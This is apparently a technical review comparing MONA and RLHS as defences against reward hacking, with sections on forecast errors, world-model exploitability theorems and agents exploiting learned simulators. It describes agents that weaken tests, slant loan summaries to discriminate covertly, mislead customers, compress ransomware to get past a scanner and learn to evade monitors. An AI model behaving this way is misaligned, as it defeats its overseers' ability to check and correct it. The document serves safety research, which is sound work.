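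Shah suggested that an overseer could watch a whole sequence of actions before rating each one. Ngo pointed out that if the sequence ended by deceiving the overseer, all the steps leading up to that would get high ratings. The MONA paper follows Ngo on this point by keeping real outcomes out of the approval.

Ngo thought an agent was unlikely to find a way to alter its training code by accident, and that one that did alter it would probably have intended to. Changing the training horizon would do little about that intention. The hacks in the coding and loan experiments developed more gradually, as ordinary training reinforced exploits the agent could carry out through its normal outputs. The experiments don't test whether an agent would break into its own training system.

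### Whether to use MONA now

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect and fix hacks before they did catastrophic harm, and advised better monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable and the monitor wasn't reliable enough to catch them all.

They apparently haven't revised that advice. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe MONA as an alternative strategy their team explored, and don't report using it to train Google's models. Most of the team's work on helping weak overseers supervise strong systems is now on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge.

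The conditions behind the advice have changed more than the advice itself. In September 2026, the AI safety institute MIRI reported in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that modern agents often cheat, sometimes after explicitly reasoning about how to fool the grader. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, add that some hacks have caused real-world incidents, and that penalising the hacks a monitor detects can teach a model to evade the monitor. They instead confine what a model learns from detected hacks to a set of parameters that they remove after training, but they have so far tested this only on small models with simple monitors.

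This makes the case for MONA stronger than it was in early 2025, but only for some kinds of cheating. MONA could remove the incentive to weaken a test at one step to pass it later. It would not stop an agent from hard-coding the expected answers in a single step, one of the forms of cheating MIRI describes. The MONA experiments with language models also had only two steps per episode, far fewer than a coding agent takes on a long task.

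## Whether simulated outcomes remove the incentive to cheat or restore it

MONA keeps results out of the overseer's rating, while RLHS shows the judge a simulated result before asking for a rating. Both methods are meant to stop agents from cheating, but they are based on different assumptions about which kind of feedback encourages it.

Liang and colleagues attribute the incentive to cheat to foresight feedback, in which a judge guesses the outcome. They reason that a chatbot can influence the judge's guess but can't influence a simulator that never receives the chatbot's words.

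Farquhar and colleagues object to rewarding results because it can teach an agent strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. They argue that RLHS addresses sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which takes only one step, but that its hindsight feedback can bring back multi-step hacks. For future superhuman models, they think it would be safer to keep foresight feedback and tackle single-step deception separately, for example by helping overseers judge better.

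### Steering a frozen copy

Farquhar and colleagues' main evidence comes from the loan task, in which an agent summarises an application without the applicant's nationality and then decides from the summary. They changed how the summary earned approval. A frozen copy of the model read the summary and accepted or rejected the loan, and the reward for that decision became the summary's approval. Training was still myopic, so the agent couldn't gain by coordinating with its later self, but it could gain by influencing the frozen copy.

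The agent quickly learned to give its summaries a positive or negative tone depending on nationality, and the frozen copy's decisions followed the tone. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the decisions changed too. In the comparison run, the approval came from a language model that rated how much the summary discussed or hinted at nationality. That agent's decisions did not depend on nationality.

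The tone can be subtle. In one example from an agent with ordinary training, the applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The rewarded decision in this data was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. The agent wrote that the debt-to-income ratio was very low when the application described the teacher as Welsh, but that the same figures left very little disposable income when it described her as English. Instructing the model to make its own decision, whatever opinions the summary contained, didn't prevent the hack.

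A short calculation shows why the two kinds of approval had different effects. The applicant's cash flow points to the rewarded decision 70% of the time, while a tone that tracks nationality points to it every time. Suppose the frozen copy goes by cash flow, except that when tone and cash flow conflict it follows the tone with probability $c$. The average approval for a slanted summary is then

$$0.7(1)+0.3\,[c(1)+(1-c)(-1)]=0.4+0.6c.$$

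A neutral summary gets 0.4, so a slanted one gets more whenever the frozen copy is at all sensitive to tone. The language-model rater can't detect the slant, but it gives neutral and slanted summaries the same score as long as it detects no hint of nationality in either, so training on its ratings doesn't favour the slant.

However, this comparison changed two things at once. The rater judged whether the summary hinted at nationality and did not predict how the loan decision would turn out. If the researchers had asked it to predict the reward for the decision, and it had been able to detect the tone, it would have favoured slanted summaries even if nobody had run the rest of the task.

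### Two similar experiments with opposite results

The rollout experiment and the RLHS shopping task have nearly the same structure.

| | RLHS shopping task | MONA rollout experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent writes | Advice about products | A summary of a loan application |
| Who acts on it | A simulated customer | A frozen copy of the model |
| What determines the reward | A judge who sees whether the purchase was suitable | A label that nationality predicts perfectly |
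| What the agent learns | More honest advice | Covert discrimination |

In both cases, the agent influences another model's decision and is rewarded according to the result. The agents learned opposite habits largely because one reward favoured suitable purchases and the other favoured discrimination.

The rollout experiment shows that if the final score is flawed, a rollout passes the flaw back to earlier steps, even when training is myopic. It doesn't show that a judge who sees simulated results will be fooled, because no judge looked at the results and the researchers had deliberately built the labels so that discriminating scored best. A person who saw the application, the summary and the rejection together might have objected, or might have missed the problem, since the summary gave an ordinary financial reason for the decision.

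The causal diagrams lead to the same conclusion. MONA's theorem assumes that no path runs from the action through later states to the approval. A rollout adds such a path through simulated later states, so the theorem no longer rules out an incentive to control those states.

### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. The further down the list a method is, the more its approval depends on the outcome the agent achieves. They expect greater dependence to raise the measured reward but make it harder to keep the agent to strategies people understand.

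The table shows how each method applies to Camera Dropbox, where the agent can push a box in front of the camera and then score twice. The right-hand column shows how that push could earn approval.

| Source of approval | How blocking the camera could earn approval |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | The agent convinces the overseer that their own plan needs a box there |
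| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The agent convinces the overseer that the box has some legitimate use there |
| The overseer delegates the prediction to a market or research team | The forecasters foresee two scores and report only that the total will be high |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in reality | The task doesn't end after one box, so the overseer pushes in another without realising why |
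| The AI finishes the task in a simulator | The AI scores twice in the simulator |
| The AI finishes the task in reality | The AI scores twice, as it would under ordinary training |

Asking overseers how they would finish the task is one of the safest options but the most restrictive, because they must be able to carry out the whole plan. Asking them how useful an action will be is less restrictive. Farquhar and colleagues expect it to be the right choice in many cases and used it in their main language-model experiments.

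If overseers finish the task themselves, they are unlikely to complete a hack that requires unusual behaviour. But they may complete one by accident, and the agent has an incentive to nudge them towards it. Farquhar and colleagues treat the loan rollout as an example, in which the frozen copy, rather than an overseer, finishes the task.

An agent that finishes the task in a perfect simulator has much the same incentives as under ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect simulator can be safer in one respect, because training can't reward the agent for exploiting features of the real world that the simulator leaves out. For example, an agent trained in a simulator with no internet connection can't learn hacks that need one. Farquhar and colleagues consider this better than nothing, but note that a developer might as well use ordinary reinforcement learning inside the simulator. Playing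 out the whole task in reality and calculating approval from the final reward recreates ordinary training.

This ordering is mostly a conjecture. The loan experiment compared only two of the methods, and the researchers left the rest to future work.

RLHS is closest to having the overseer finish the task in a simulator, except that a simulated customer finishes it. The chatbot takes no further steps after the conversation, which limits its ability to set up multi-step hacks. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that one simple query to a world model may not capture long, multi-stage processes, and suggest simulations that develop as the user interacts with them. If the chatbot also kept acting inside such a simulation, RLHS would be closer to ordinary reinforcement learning, and a more realistic simulation could strengthen the incentive for these hacks.

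### What a prediction market would reward

Farquhar and colleagues use a prediction market to show that delegating to a stronger forecaster can be dangerous, even though nobody has to observe the real outcome. Traders in such a market buy and sell contracts whose payout depends on a future event, so the price serves as a forecast.

Suppose a contract pays the reward for the loan decision. With a neutral summary, it should trade at about 0.4. The agent then writes a slanted summary, and a trader notices that its tone reveals the applicant's nationality. If the decision-maker follows the tone half the time when it conflicts with the cash flow, the contract is worth 0.7, so the trader buys until the price reaches 0.7. The overseer sees the higher price and gives the slanted summary more approval.

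The traders have forecast the reward correctly and earn nothing extra by explaining that it comes from discrimination, so the overseer can reinforce the hack without learning that it exists. Farquhar and colleagues call this a principal-agent problem, in which the overseer depends on people who know more and have different interests. When a market provides the approval, MONA limits the agent to plans that the traders understand, but the overseer may not understand them.

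A perfect market would undo MONA completely. If the price always equals the agent's future reward, the immediate reward plus the price is exactly what ordinary reinforcement learning maximises. Keeping the real outcome out of the approval does not prevent this, because the price contains the same information.

The MONA team has been inconsistent about markets. In the first version of the paper, from January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues list prediction markets, tournaments and research projects as acceptable sources of approval, provided they don't use the actual outcome. They also warn about the traders. The revised version, from April 2025, keeps both passages. Around the time of the revision, the team took the firmer position that the overseer can't use a highly accurate simulator, such as a prediction market, to predict a result and then rate it, because this would bring back the incentive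 for multi-step hacks.

These statements are compatible if forecasts may inform the overseer's judgement but not replace it. A research team could explain that blocking the camera lets the agent score twice, and the overseer could then reject the plan. A price alone would not give the overseer a reason to reject it. But this distinction is hard to apply consistently. Farquhar and colleagues describe the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks as a special case of MONA, although its reward is only a forecast of a measured outcome.

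### A learned overseer in Camera Dropbox

In the original Camera Dropbox experiments, approval came from a policy that already behaved as intended. Nathan Heath replaced this "oracle" with a learned overseer in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. One classifier estimated the probability that a step would lead to intended behaviour, and another the probability that it would lead to hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

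| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with oracle approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath trained only the agent in the last row. That agent neither hacked nor did the task properly in about 88% of episodes. It trained for only 1,536 steps, or about 30 full-length episodes, compared with roughly a million steps in the original experiments. Most of Heath's configurations also had only one run.

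The absence of hacking is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack, and the classifiers may have been too weak to teach it any coherent behaviour. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the hacking back.

The overseer also included a classifier trained specifically to predict the hack, and MONA is meant to work without such help. Heath didn't test approval based on rollouts or simulated outcomes, so these results can't settle the dispute with RLHS. They do show that an agent can become much less competent when a learned overseer replaces a perfect one, at least with so little training.

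### What each side needs to be true

RLHS needs judges who can recognise a bad result. This was easy in the shopping task, where product features were clear-cut, such as whether a television had 8K resolution, and the chatbot couldn't change them. In longer tasks, an agent often produces the evidence that people later use to judge its work, such as tests, records or the final report. If the agent has tampered with that evidence, an accurate simulator will predict the tampered version, and the judge may mistake a failure for a success.

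MONA needs overseers who can tell whether an action is useful without seeing its result. The shopping experiments are evidence against relying on this when an agent gives advice. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings of single conversations was close to a MONA agent, because its reward came from someone's opinion of how useful the advice would be, and it learned to mislead customers. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can't solve sycophancy, so their preferred approach depends on another method to make overseers harder to fool.

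MONA also has to prevent enough harm to justify ignoring useful information about results. Farquhar and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an agent trained to make money that starts sending phishing emails containing ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code, and ordinary training against the scanner might then teach the agent to compress the code to get it through. Under MONA, the agent gains nothing by compressing the code, because compression doesn't look more useful to the overseer, even if the overseer has never thought of it as a way to evade the scanner.

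A judge of simulated results would reward the compressed code if shown only the agent's income, but not if also shown the victims. RLHS is safest when the simulation shows the judge everything that matters, which is harder to ensure as tasks get longer.

Both sides can therefore be right about the cases they tested. Simulated outcomes can discourage a lie told in a single exchange if the judge can check the outcome independently, but they can also encourage a plan in which an early step corrupts the later score. The methods conflict when the same assistant gives advice and also acts over many steps.

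### An experiment with both kinds of cheating

A test to decide between the methods would need a task in which an agent could cheat in either way. In one hypothetical design, a shopping assistant first turns a customer's long request into a list of requirements, then uses the list to recommend a product. A simulated customer trusts the assistant and buys what it recommends. A simulator reports the product's features, and the judge checks them against the assistant's list. The researchers keep the original request to measure the customer's true utility.

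Suppose the customer needs 8K resolution and no television in the shop has it. The recommendation could then receive the following ratings.

| Assistant's behaviour | Immediate rating | Rating after simulated purchase | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists 8K and admits that nothing is suitable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lists 8K and falsely claims that a television has it | +1 | -1 | -1 |
| Leaves 8K off the list and recommends a television | +1 | +1 | -1 |

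Simulating the purchase exposes the false claim, but it doesn't expose the missing requirement, because the judge relies on the assistant's list.

Researchers could train four groups of agents on this task. Two would receive ratings for their recommendations immediately, and two after a simulated purchase. Within each pair, one group would use ordinary training, which gives the list credit for the later rating, and the other would use myopic training, which doesn't. In every group, a separate rater would score the list for accuracy but not completeness, much as the rater in MONA's coding task checked that tests were correct but not whether they were thorough.

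If both sides are right, agents trained myopically on immediate ratings should learn to make false claims. Agents given ordinary training on immediate ratings might make false claims, shorten their lists or do both. Ordinary training on simulated purchases should stop the false claims but encourage shortened lists, while myopic training on simulated purchases should encourage neither. This last combination would use RLHS to judge the recommendation and MONA to keep the result from rewarding the list. MONA's coding task is a precedent, since it did not credit the tests with the reward for the code.

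If agents with simulated purchases and ordinary training didn't learn to shorten their lists, even though the judge never saw the original request, MONA's warning would look overstated for this kind of task. If those agents learned to shorten their lists but the myopic agents didn't, that would suggest developers can use simulated results safely as long as earlier steps get no credit for them. Another group could test rollouts directly by letting a frozen copy of the agent make the recommendation and using the judge's rating as approval for the list. Farquhar and colleagues would expect this group to shorten its lists despite the myopic training.

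The researchers could also vary the probability that the judge checks the original request and notices the missing requirement. As in the earlier shopper example, cheating would be the better strategy whenever that probability was below 1/2. Training agents with probabilities above and below 1/2 would show how reliable a judge has to be in practice.

Some runs should start with an agent that already shortens its lists, as in the Camera Dropbox test where MONA training had to remove an existing hack.

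## Whether a forecaster can be accurate enough to optimise against

RLHS and MONA obtain their forecasts differently, but both train an agent to do whatever the forecaster rates highly. As the shopper example showed, a forecaster that is right on average can still be badly wrong about the plan the agent ends up with, because searching for plans with high forecasts also finds plans the forecaster overestimates.

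### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose an agent compares $n$ plans that are all worth exactly 0. Each forecast has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent picks the plan with the highest forecast, which here is simply the plan with the largest error. The average size of that error is a special case of a formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022):

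$$n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,\phi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx,$$

where $\phi$ is the bell curve and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a single error is below $x$.

| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the best-looking plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |

The forecaster is equally accurate in every row. The overestimate grows only because the agent has more errors to choose from.

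Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and illustrated it with the three-plan case. They cite sources going back to a 1971 article on competitive bidding. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* also draws on a 1984 paper by Harrison and March about surprises after decisions.

The effect weakens when some plans are clearly better than others. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) calculated that if the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 and the best-looking plan really is the best 73% of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%.

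Overestimates become dangerous when the forecaster is less reliable about bad plans than about good ones. If every plan is worth 0, the agent loses nothing by picking an overestimated one. But suppose one plan is worth 2 and its forecast is exact, while all the others are worth 0 and have errors like those above. With one bad plan, there is a 2% chance that it looks better than the good plan. With ten bad plans, the chance that at least one does is 21%, and with a hundred it is 90%. A forecaster is probably more accurate on ordinary plans than on strange ones, so an agent that considers many strange plans may be in this position.

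Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each forecast towards what was plausible beforehand. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes a paper from a year later that also used this Bayesian approach. If true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $s$, and the forecast's error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the best estimate is the forecast multiplied by

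$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}.$$

With both standard deviations at 1, a noisy forecast of 2.5 shrinks to 1.25. The exact forecast of 2 stays at 2, so the agent chooses the good plan. But this correction requires someone to know which forecasts are noisy. If the forecaster confidently overestimates some plans, their forecasts stay high and the agent will still choose them.

As with RLHS, only forecast errors that differ between candidates can change which one is chosen. According to *Search or Scoring?* (2026), a study of planners that use visual world models, when these differences in error are small compared with the gap between good and bad candidates, a planner fails because it never tried a good one. When they are large, the candidate that looks best is usually the most overrated one. These results assume that the errors don't affect which candidates are considered, but during training they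 do, because earlier forecasts determine what the agent tries next.

### A world model that ranks policies backwards

The calculations above depend on how the errors are distributed. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) instead defines model exploitation by the order in which a world model ranks policies. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the average return of policy $\pi$ when the world changes according to $T$, and let $\hat T$ be the world model's version of $T$. The world model is exploitable, relative to a task and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

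$$J_T(\pi)>J_T(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat T}(\pi')>J_{\hat T}(\pi).$$

The policy $\pi'$ does better than $\pi$ in the world model but worse in reality. Both comparisons use the same reward function, so the reversal comes from wrong predictions about what happens next.

This definition adapts an earlier one from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders in the same environment. Usually one is the true reward and the other is the proxy the agent trains on.

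In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. It sometimes gives a better plan the same score as a worse one, but it never scores the worse one higher.

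The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. Its true value is 1.5, but its proxy value is 0.5. Another policy always cleans only the attic and has a true value and a proxy value of 1. The proxy therefore ranks the second policy higher, even though its true value is lower.

### Why large sets of policies contain a reversal

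*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that reversals are unavoidable in large enough sets of policies unless the model is trivial (it gives every policy in the set the same value) or equivalent to reality (it ranks all of them correctly). An equivalent model can still make wrong predictions, as long as they never affect the ranking.

The easiest case is the set of all non-stationary policies, whose choices can depend on more than the present state. The proof follows one that Skalse and colleagues gave for rewards. Suppose no policy has a higher value than another in the world model but a lower value in reality. Then some policy is best in both, and some policy is worst in both. An agent could flip a weighted coin at the start to decide which of these two policies to follow throughout. As the chance of following the best policy rises from 0 to 1, the value of this mixture rises linearly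 in both the world model and reality.

Suppose the world model gives some other policy the same value as the mixture with a 40% chance of the best policy, but the policy is really worth the same as the 60% mixture. The 50% mixture then has a higher value than the policy in the world model but a lower one in reality, which is a reversal. To avoid any reversal, the two percentages must match for every policy, and then the world model ranks all policies correctly.

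This argument doesn't work for stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. Flipping a coin once and then walking left or right to the end of a hallway is very different from flipping a coin at every step. The proofs for stationary policies therefore use small changes in the action probabilities. They apply to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy and every policy close enough to it.

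For rewards, Skalse and colleagues use the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a),$$

where $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. A reward function is therefore a flat slope over the space of these visit counts. If two slopes point in different directions, some small step goes up one and down the other.

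A world model changes the visit counts themselves, so the return isn't linear in its predictions and that proof fails. The 2026 paper relies on a weaker property. In a finite environment, a policy's return is always a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so it changes smoothly and has a direction of steepest increase at each policy. The proof compares that direction in the world model with the direction in reality:

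- If the directions differ at some policy, a small change to that policy raises its return in one and lowers it in the other. The policies just before and just after this point form a reversed pair.
- If the directions agree throughout the open set, the special form of the return extends the agreement to all stationary policies. The world model then ranks every policy correctly.

The result still holds when the agent is restricted to the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best achievable return, or to policies that are almost deterministic. The same proof gives Skalse and colleagues' theorem when applied to two reward functions instead of two world models.

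### Turning exploitation into reward hacking

Any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking. Take a pair in which $\pi$ is better in reality and $\pi'$ is better in the world model. Then define a new reward function,

$$R'(s,a)=F_T^{\pi'}(s,a)-F_T^{\pi}(s,a),$$

which rewards each action according to how much more often $\pi'$ takes it than $\pi$ does in the real environment. With this reward, $\pi'$ beats $\pi$ by the sum of the squared differences in their visit counts. The original reward prefers $\pi$, so the two reward functions are hackable.

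This translation is narrow because the new reward function only has to reverse the order of one chosen pair and does not have to reproduce any of the world model's other mistakes.

A difference between reward functions can't always be translated into an error about the world. Suppose one function rewards pressing a red button and another rewards pressing a green one, whatever the state. The two functions rank a policy that always presses red and one that always presses green in opposite order. But the total reward for these policies doesn't depend on how the world responds, so no error about the world could produce this difference.

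### Finitely many policies

Skalse and colleagues' second theorem is more encouraging. They show that for any true reward function and any finite set of policies with at least two different patterns of visits, there is a proxy that never reverses the true ranking of two policies, yet is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. The proof gradually changes the true reward function into one that does reverse a pair. When an unequal pair first becomes tied, the changed function has lost a distinction without reversing any pair, so it can serve as the proxy. The cleaning robot's proxy that ignores the kitchen is an example.

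*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, every pair of policies becomes tied at the same moment, and the proxy is then trivial.

The paper also shows that this guarantee doesn't carry over to world models. Its counterexample has two states and three policies. The first policy earns the full reward in both states, the second earns nothing in either, and the third earns the full reward in one state and nothing in the other. Whatever the world model predicts, the first policy comes out best and the second worst. Every world model therefore ranks these policies perfectly, so no world model can rank them imperfectly but safely.

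The paper presents this counterexample as evidence that exploitation persists in finite sets, but nothing can go wrong in the example. It shows only that the existence theorem for rewards has no general equivalent for world models. The paper leaves open under what conditions an equivalent would hold.

Other finite sets contain reversals, and even tiny errors can cause them. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two actions. Suppose the first succeeds 50% of the time and the second 49%, but the world model predicts 51% for the second. The agent then picks the second, which is worse. If the model's error and the gap between the actions were both a thousand times smaller, the agent would still pick the worse action, but it would lose a thousand times less.

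A large error can also be harmless. In another example from the same paper, the world model always gets one detail of the next state wrong, but that detail has no effect on reward, so the model still gives the correct value for every policy. Whether an error matters depends on how its effect on estimated value compares with the difference in value between the options.

### The simulation lemma

A designer might accept small reversals if large ones were impossible. That requires a limit on how far the return in a world model can be from the return in reality. Kearns and Singh introduced such a limit, the simulation lemma, in 2002. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the reward function is correct. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, over every state and action. For any policy, the difference in return is then at most

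$$\frac{\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof adds a fresh error at every step without limit. Over a long horizon, it can count more misplaced probability than there is probability to misplace. They instead track how much the predicted and real states still overlap. At least a share $(1-\delta)$ of the overlap survives each step, so at least $(1-\delta)^t$ remains after $t$ steps. Only the rest can change the return, by at most 1 per step, which gives

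$$B=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[1-(1-\delta)^t\big]=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the highest possible return is 100. For an error of 1% per step, the old limit on the forecast's error is 99 and the new one is 49.7, so the forecast can still be wrong by about half the maximum return. For an error of 5%, the old limit is 495, which is uninformative because it exceeds the maximum return, and the new one is 83.2. Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches their new limit exactly, so the limit can't be tightened without further assumptions.

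An agent that chooses the best policy in the world model can do up to $2B$ worse in reality than the truly best policy would. The model's estimate may be up to $B$ too low for the truly best policy and up to $B$ too high for the policy the agent chooses.

### The safe horizon

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses this result to rule out large reversals. It calls a world model $\varepsilon$-exploitable if some pair of policies satisfies

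$$J_T(\pi)-J_T(\pi')>\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat T}(\pi')-J_{\hat T}(\pi)>\varepsilon.$$

For such a pair, adding the two differences shows that the model's errors about $\pi$ and $\pi'$ total more than $2\varepsilon$. Each error is at most $B$, so this is impossible when $B$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$. Solving $B=\varepsilon$ for the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, gives the safe horizon:

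$$H=\frac12\left[\sqrt{\frac{4\varepsilon}{\delta}+(1-\varepsilon)^2}+\varepsilon+1\right].$$

Up to this horizon, no set of policies contains a reversal larger than $\varepsilon$. The table gives the result for $\varepsilon=1$, the most reward an agent can earn in one step.

| Largest error per step, $\delta$ | Safe horizon | Largest safe discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 0.760 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 0.909 |
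| 0.001 | 32.6 | 0.969 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 0.990 |

Cutting the model's error a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, extends the safe horizon only about ninefold. But a fixed tolerance of 1 becomes stricter as the horizon grows, because the total return grows too. If the designer tolerates reversals of up to 10% of the maximum return, the same formulas give a safe horizon of about 12 steps for an error of 0.01 and about 1,100 steps for an error of 0.0001.

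The harder requirement is keeping the error small for every action in every state, because $\delta$ is the largest error. If the model is perfect except for one action in one state, where its prediction is completely wrong, then $\delta=1$ and the safe horizon is 2 steps. A low average error on test data can't rule this out, since the test data may not include that action in that state.

Zhu and colleagues derive a less demanding condition for changing from one policy to another. They average the model's errors over the states and actions each policy would reach, weighting the errors by how much they could affect the return. If the predicted gain is larger than the two policies' combined error limits, the change is a real improvement. On three sets of tool-use tasks, a small Llama model succeeded 63% of the time on its own, 51% when it always followed its world model, and 92% with a check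 based on this idea. But the condition requires evidence about the states and actions the new policy would reach. Zhu and colleagues warn that a guarantee based on the old policy's data may not hold if the new policy takes actions missing from those data.

By these results, MONA's myopic training stops errors about the next state from affecting the total, because its horizon is one step, but it doesn't reduce an overseer's mistakes about an action's usefulness. MONA puts the forecast in the reward, so those mistakes are errors in the reward function. Lobel and Parr's full formula includes this kind of error as $\epsilon_R$, and with $\gamma=0$ the limit is $\epsilon_R$.

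### How much the theorems prove

The theorems about large policy sets prove that a reversed pair of policies exists, but not that training will find it or that it will do much harm. In the proof for stationary policies, the pair comes from a very small change to one policy, so the two may have almost the same value. The theorems also apply equally to a nearly perfect world model and a useless one, provided neither is trivial or equivalent to reality.

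Some reversals are harmless. Skalse and colleagues note that their definition counts behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, although an agent is unlikely to discover such behaviour by optimising the proxy. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They call their definition arguably too strict, and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also calls the definition particularly strict.

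The safe horizon has the opposite weakness. A model that fails the safe-horizon test may still be safe to use, because the test assumes the worst possible arrangement of errors. The 2026 paper compares actual reversals with the theoretical maximum in an environment with three states and a discount factor of 0.9. For one exploitable world model, the largest reversal was 0.66, while the theoretical maximum was 8.79. For another, the figures were 4.35 and 8.52. A third model had an error of 0.14 and a theoretical maximum of 5.58, but it ranked every policy in the comparison correctly.

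Whether training finds a damaging reversal depends on where the errors are and how the agent searches, and the theorems cover neither. More powerful search doesn't always exploit the errors more. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), all the planners predicted returns about 2 higher than they achieved, but there was no evidence that combining gradients with sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone. Average prediction error is also a poor guide to a model's usefulness for planning. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) found that improvements in planning tracked a decision-based measure more closely than prediction error.

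Apparently no one has published a rebuttal of the 2026 theorems. A follow-up, *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026), repeats that exploitation is essentially unavoidable for imperfect models, but adds that in practice exploitation is concentrated where the model is uncertain because it has seen little data. If so, designers can look for the worst errors there without making the model accurate everywhere.

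## Experiments in which agents exploited learned simulators

Researchers have trained agents inside learned simulators of games, robots and conversations, then tested them outside them, to see whether training finds the errors that are possible according to the theorems. When an agent exploits such errors, its success rate usually rises in the simulator but stalls or falls outside it.

### The game in which monsters stopped shooting

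Ha and Schmidhuber described an early case in *World Models* (2018). They trained a neural network to predict what happens next in a scene from the video game Doom where the player has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters. An agent then learned to play entirely inside the network's predictions. Its score was the number of steps it survived, up to 2,100.

In some early runs, the agent found a way of moving that kept the monsters in the learned simulator from ever firing. It could also make a fireball disappear while it was forming, but neither trick worked in the real game.

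The researchers could make the predictions more or less random by changing a setting called the temperature.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the predicted monsters didn't shoot, no matter what the agent did. The agent got a nearly perfect score in the learned game but did slightly worse in the real one than random play, which averaged 210. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made the learned game harder and exploits less reliable. Too much randomness made it hard for the agent to learn anything, and the researchers could identify the best setting only by testing agents in the real game.

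### Robots trained in generated video

In 2026, several groups trained robots in a similar way. Their policies map camera images to arm movements. A video model predicts what the cameras will show after each block of movements, and the policy uses those predicted images to choose its next movements. A separate reward model scores the predicted images for success or progress.

Training an agent inside a learned world model can make good use of scarce data. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared several methods, allowing each 2,500 attempts per group of tasks in LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. The starting policy succeeded 40.5% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 44.6%. Using the attempts to build a world model and then training the policy inside it raised the success rate to 69.5%.

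But the video model sometimes showed the robot grasping an object when the same movements would have missed it. Jiang and colleagues call such errors hallucinations. If the reward model scores the predicted frames as a success, training reinforces movements that would miss the object. As training continued, success in the world model could rise while success in LIBERO lagged behind.

*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) traced many of these errors to the training data. Video models for robots usually learn from human demonstrations, which mostly show successful attempts. When a policy did something that should have failed, a model trained on demonstrations often predicted success anyway. Policies trained inside such a model learned to exploit these mistakes, and their success rate on the real robot fell.

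To fix this, they let a robot play. A vision-language model suggested tasks based on what was on the table, and a general-purpose robot policy attempted them for up to eight hours without supervision. The resulting 30 hours of data contained many slips, collisions and missed grasps. A policy first trained on fewer than ten demonstrations improved its real-world success rate by up to 65% after further training inside the new world model.

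Variety alone did not explain the improvement. The researchers also asked people to move the robot without a set task. A world model trained on those data was the worst at predicting how well policies would do, and its predictions were often blurry. Yin and colleagues suggest that the people's movements were too unlike those of the policies.

### Comparing predicted and real success

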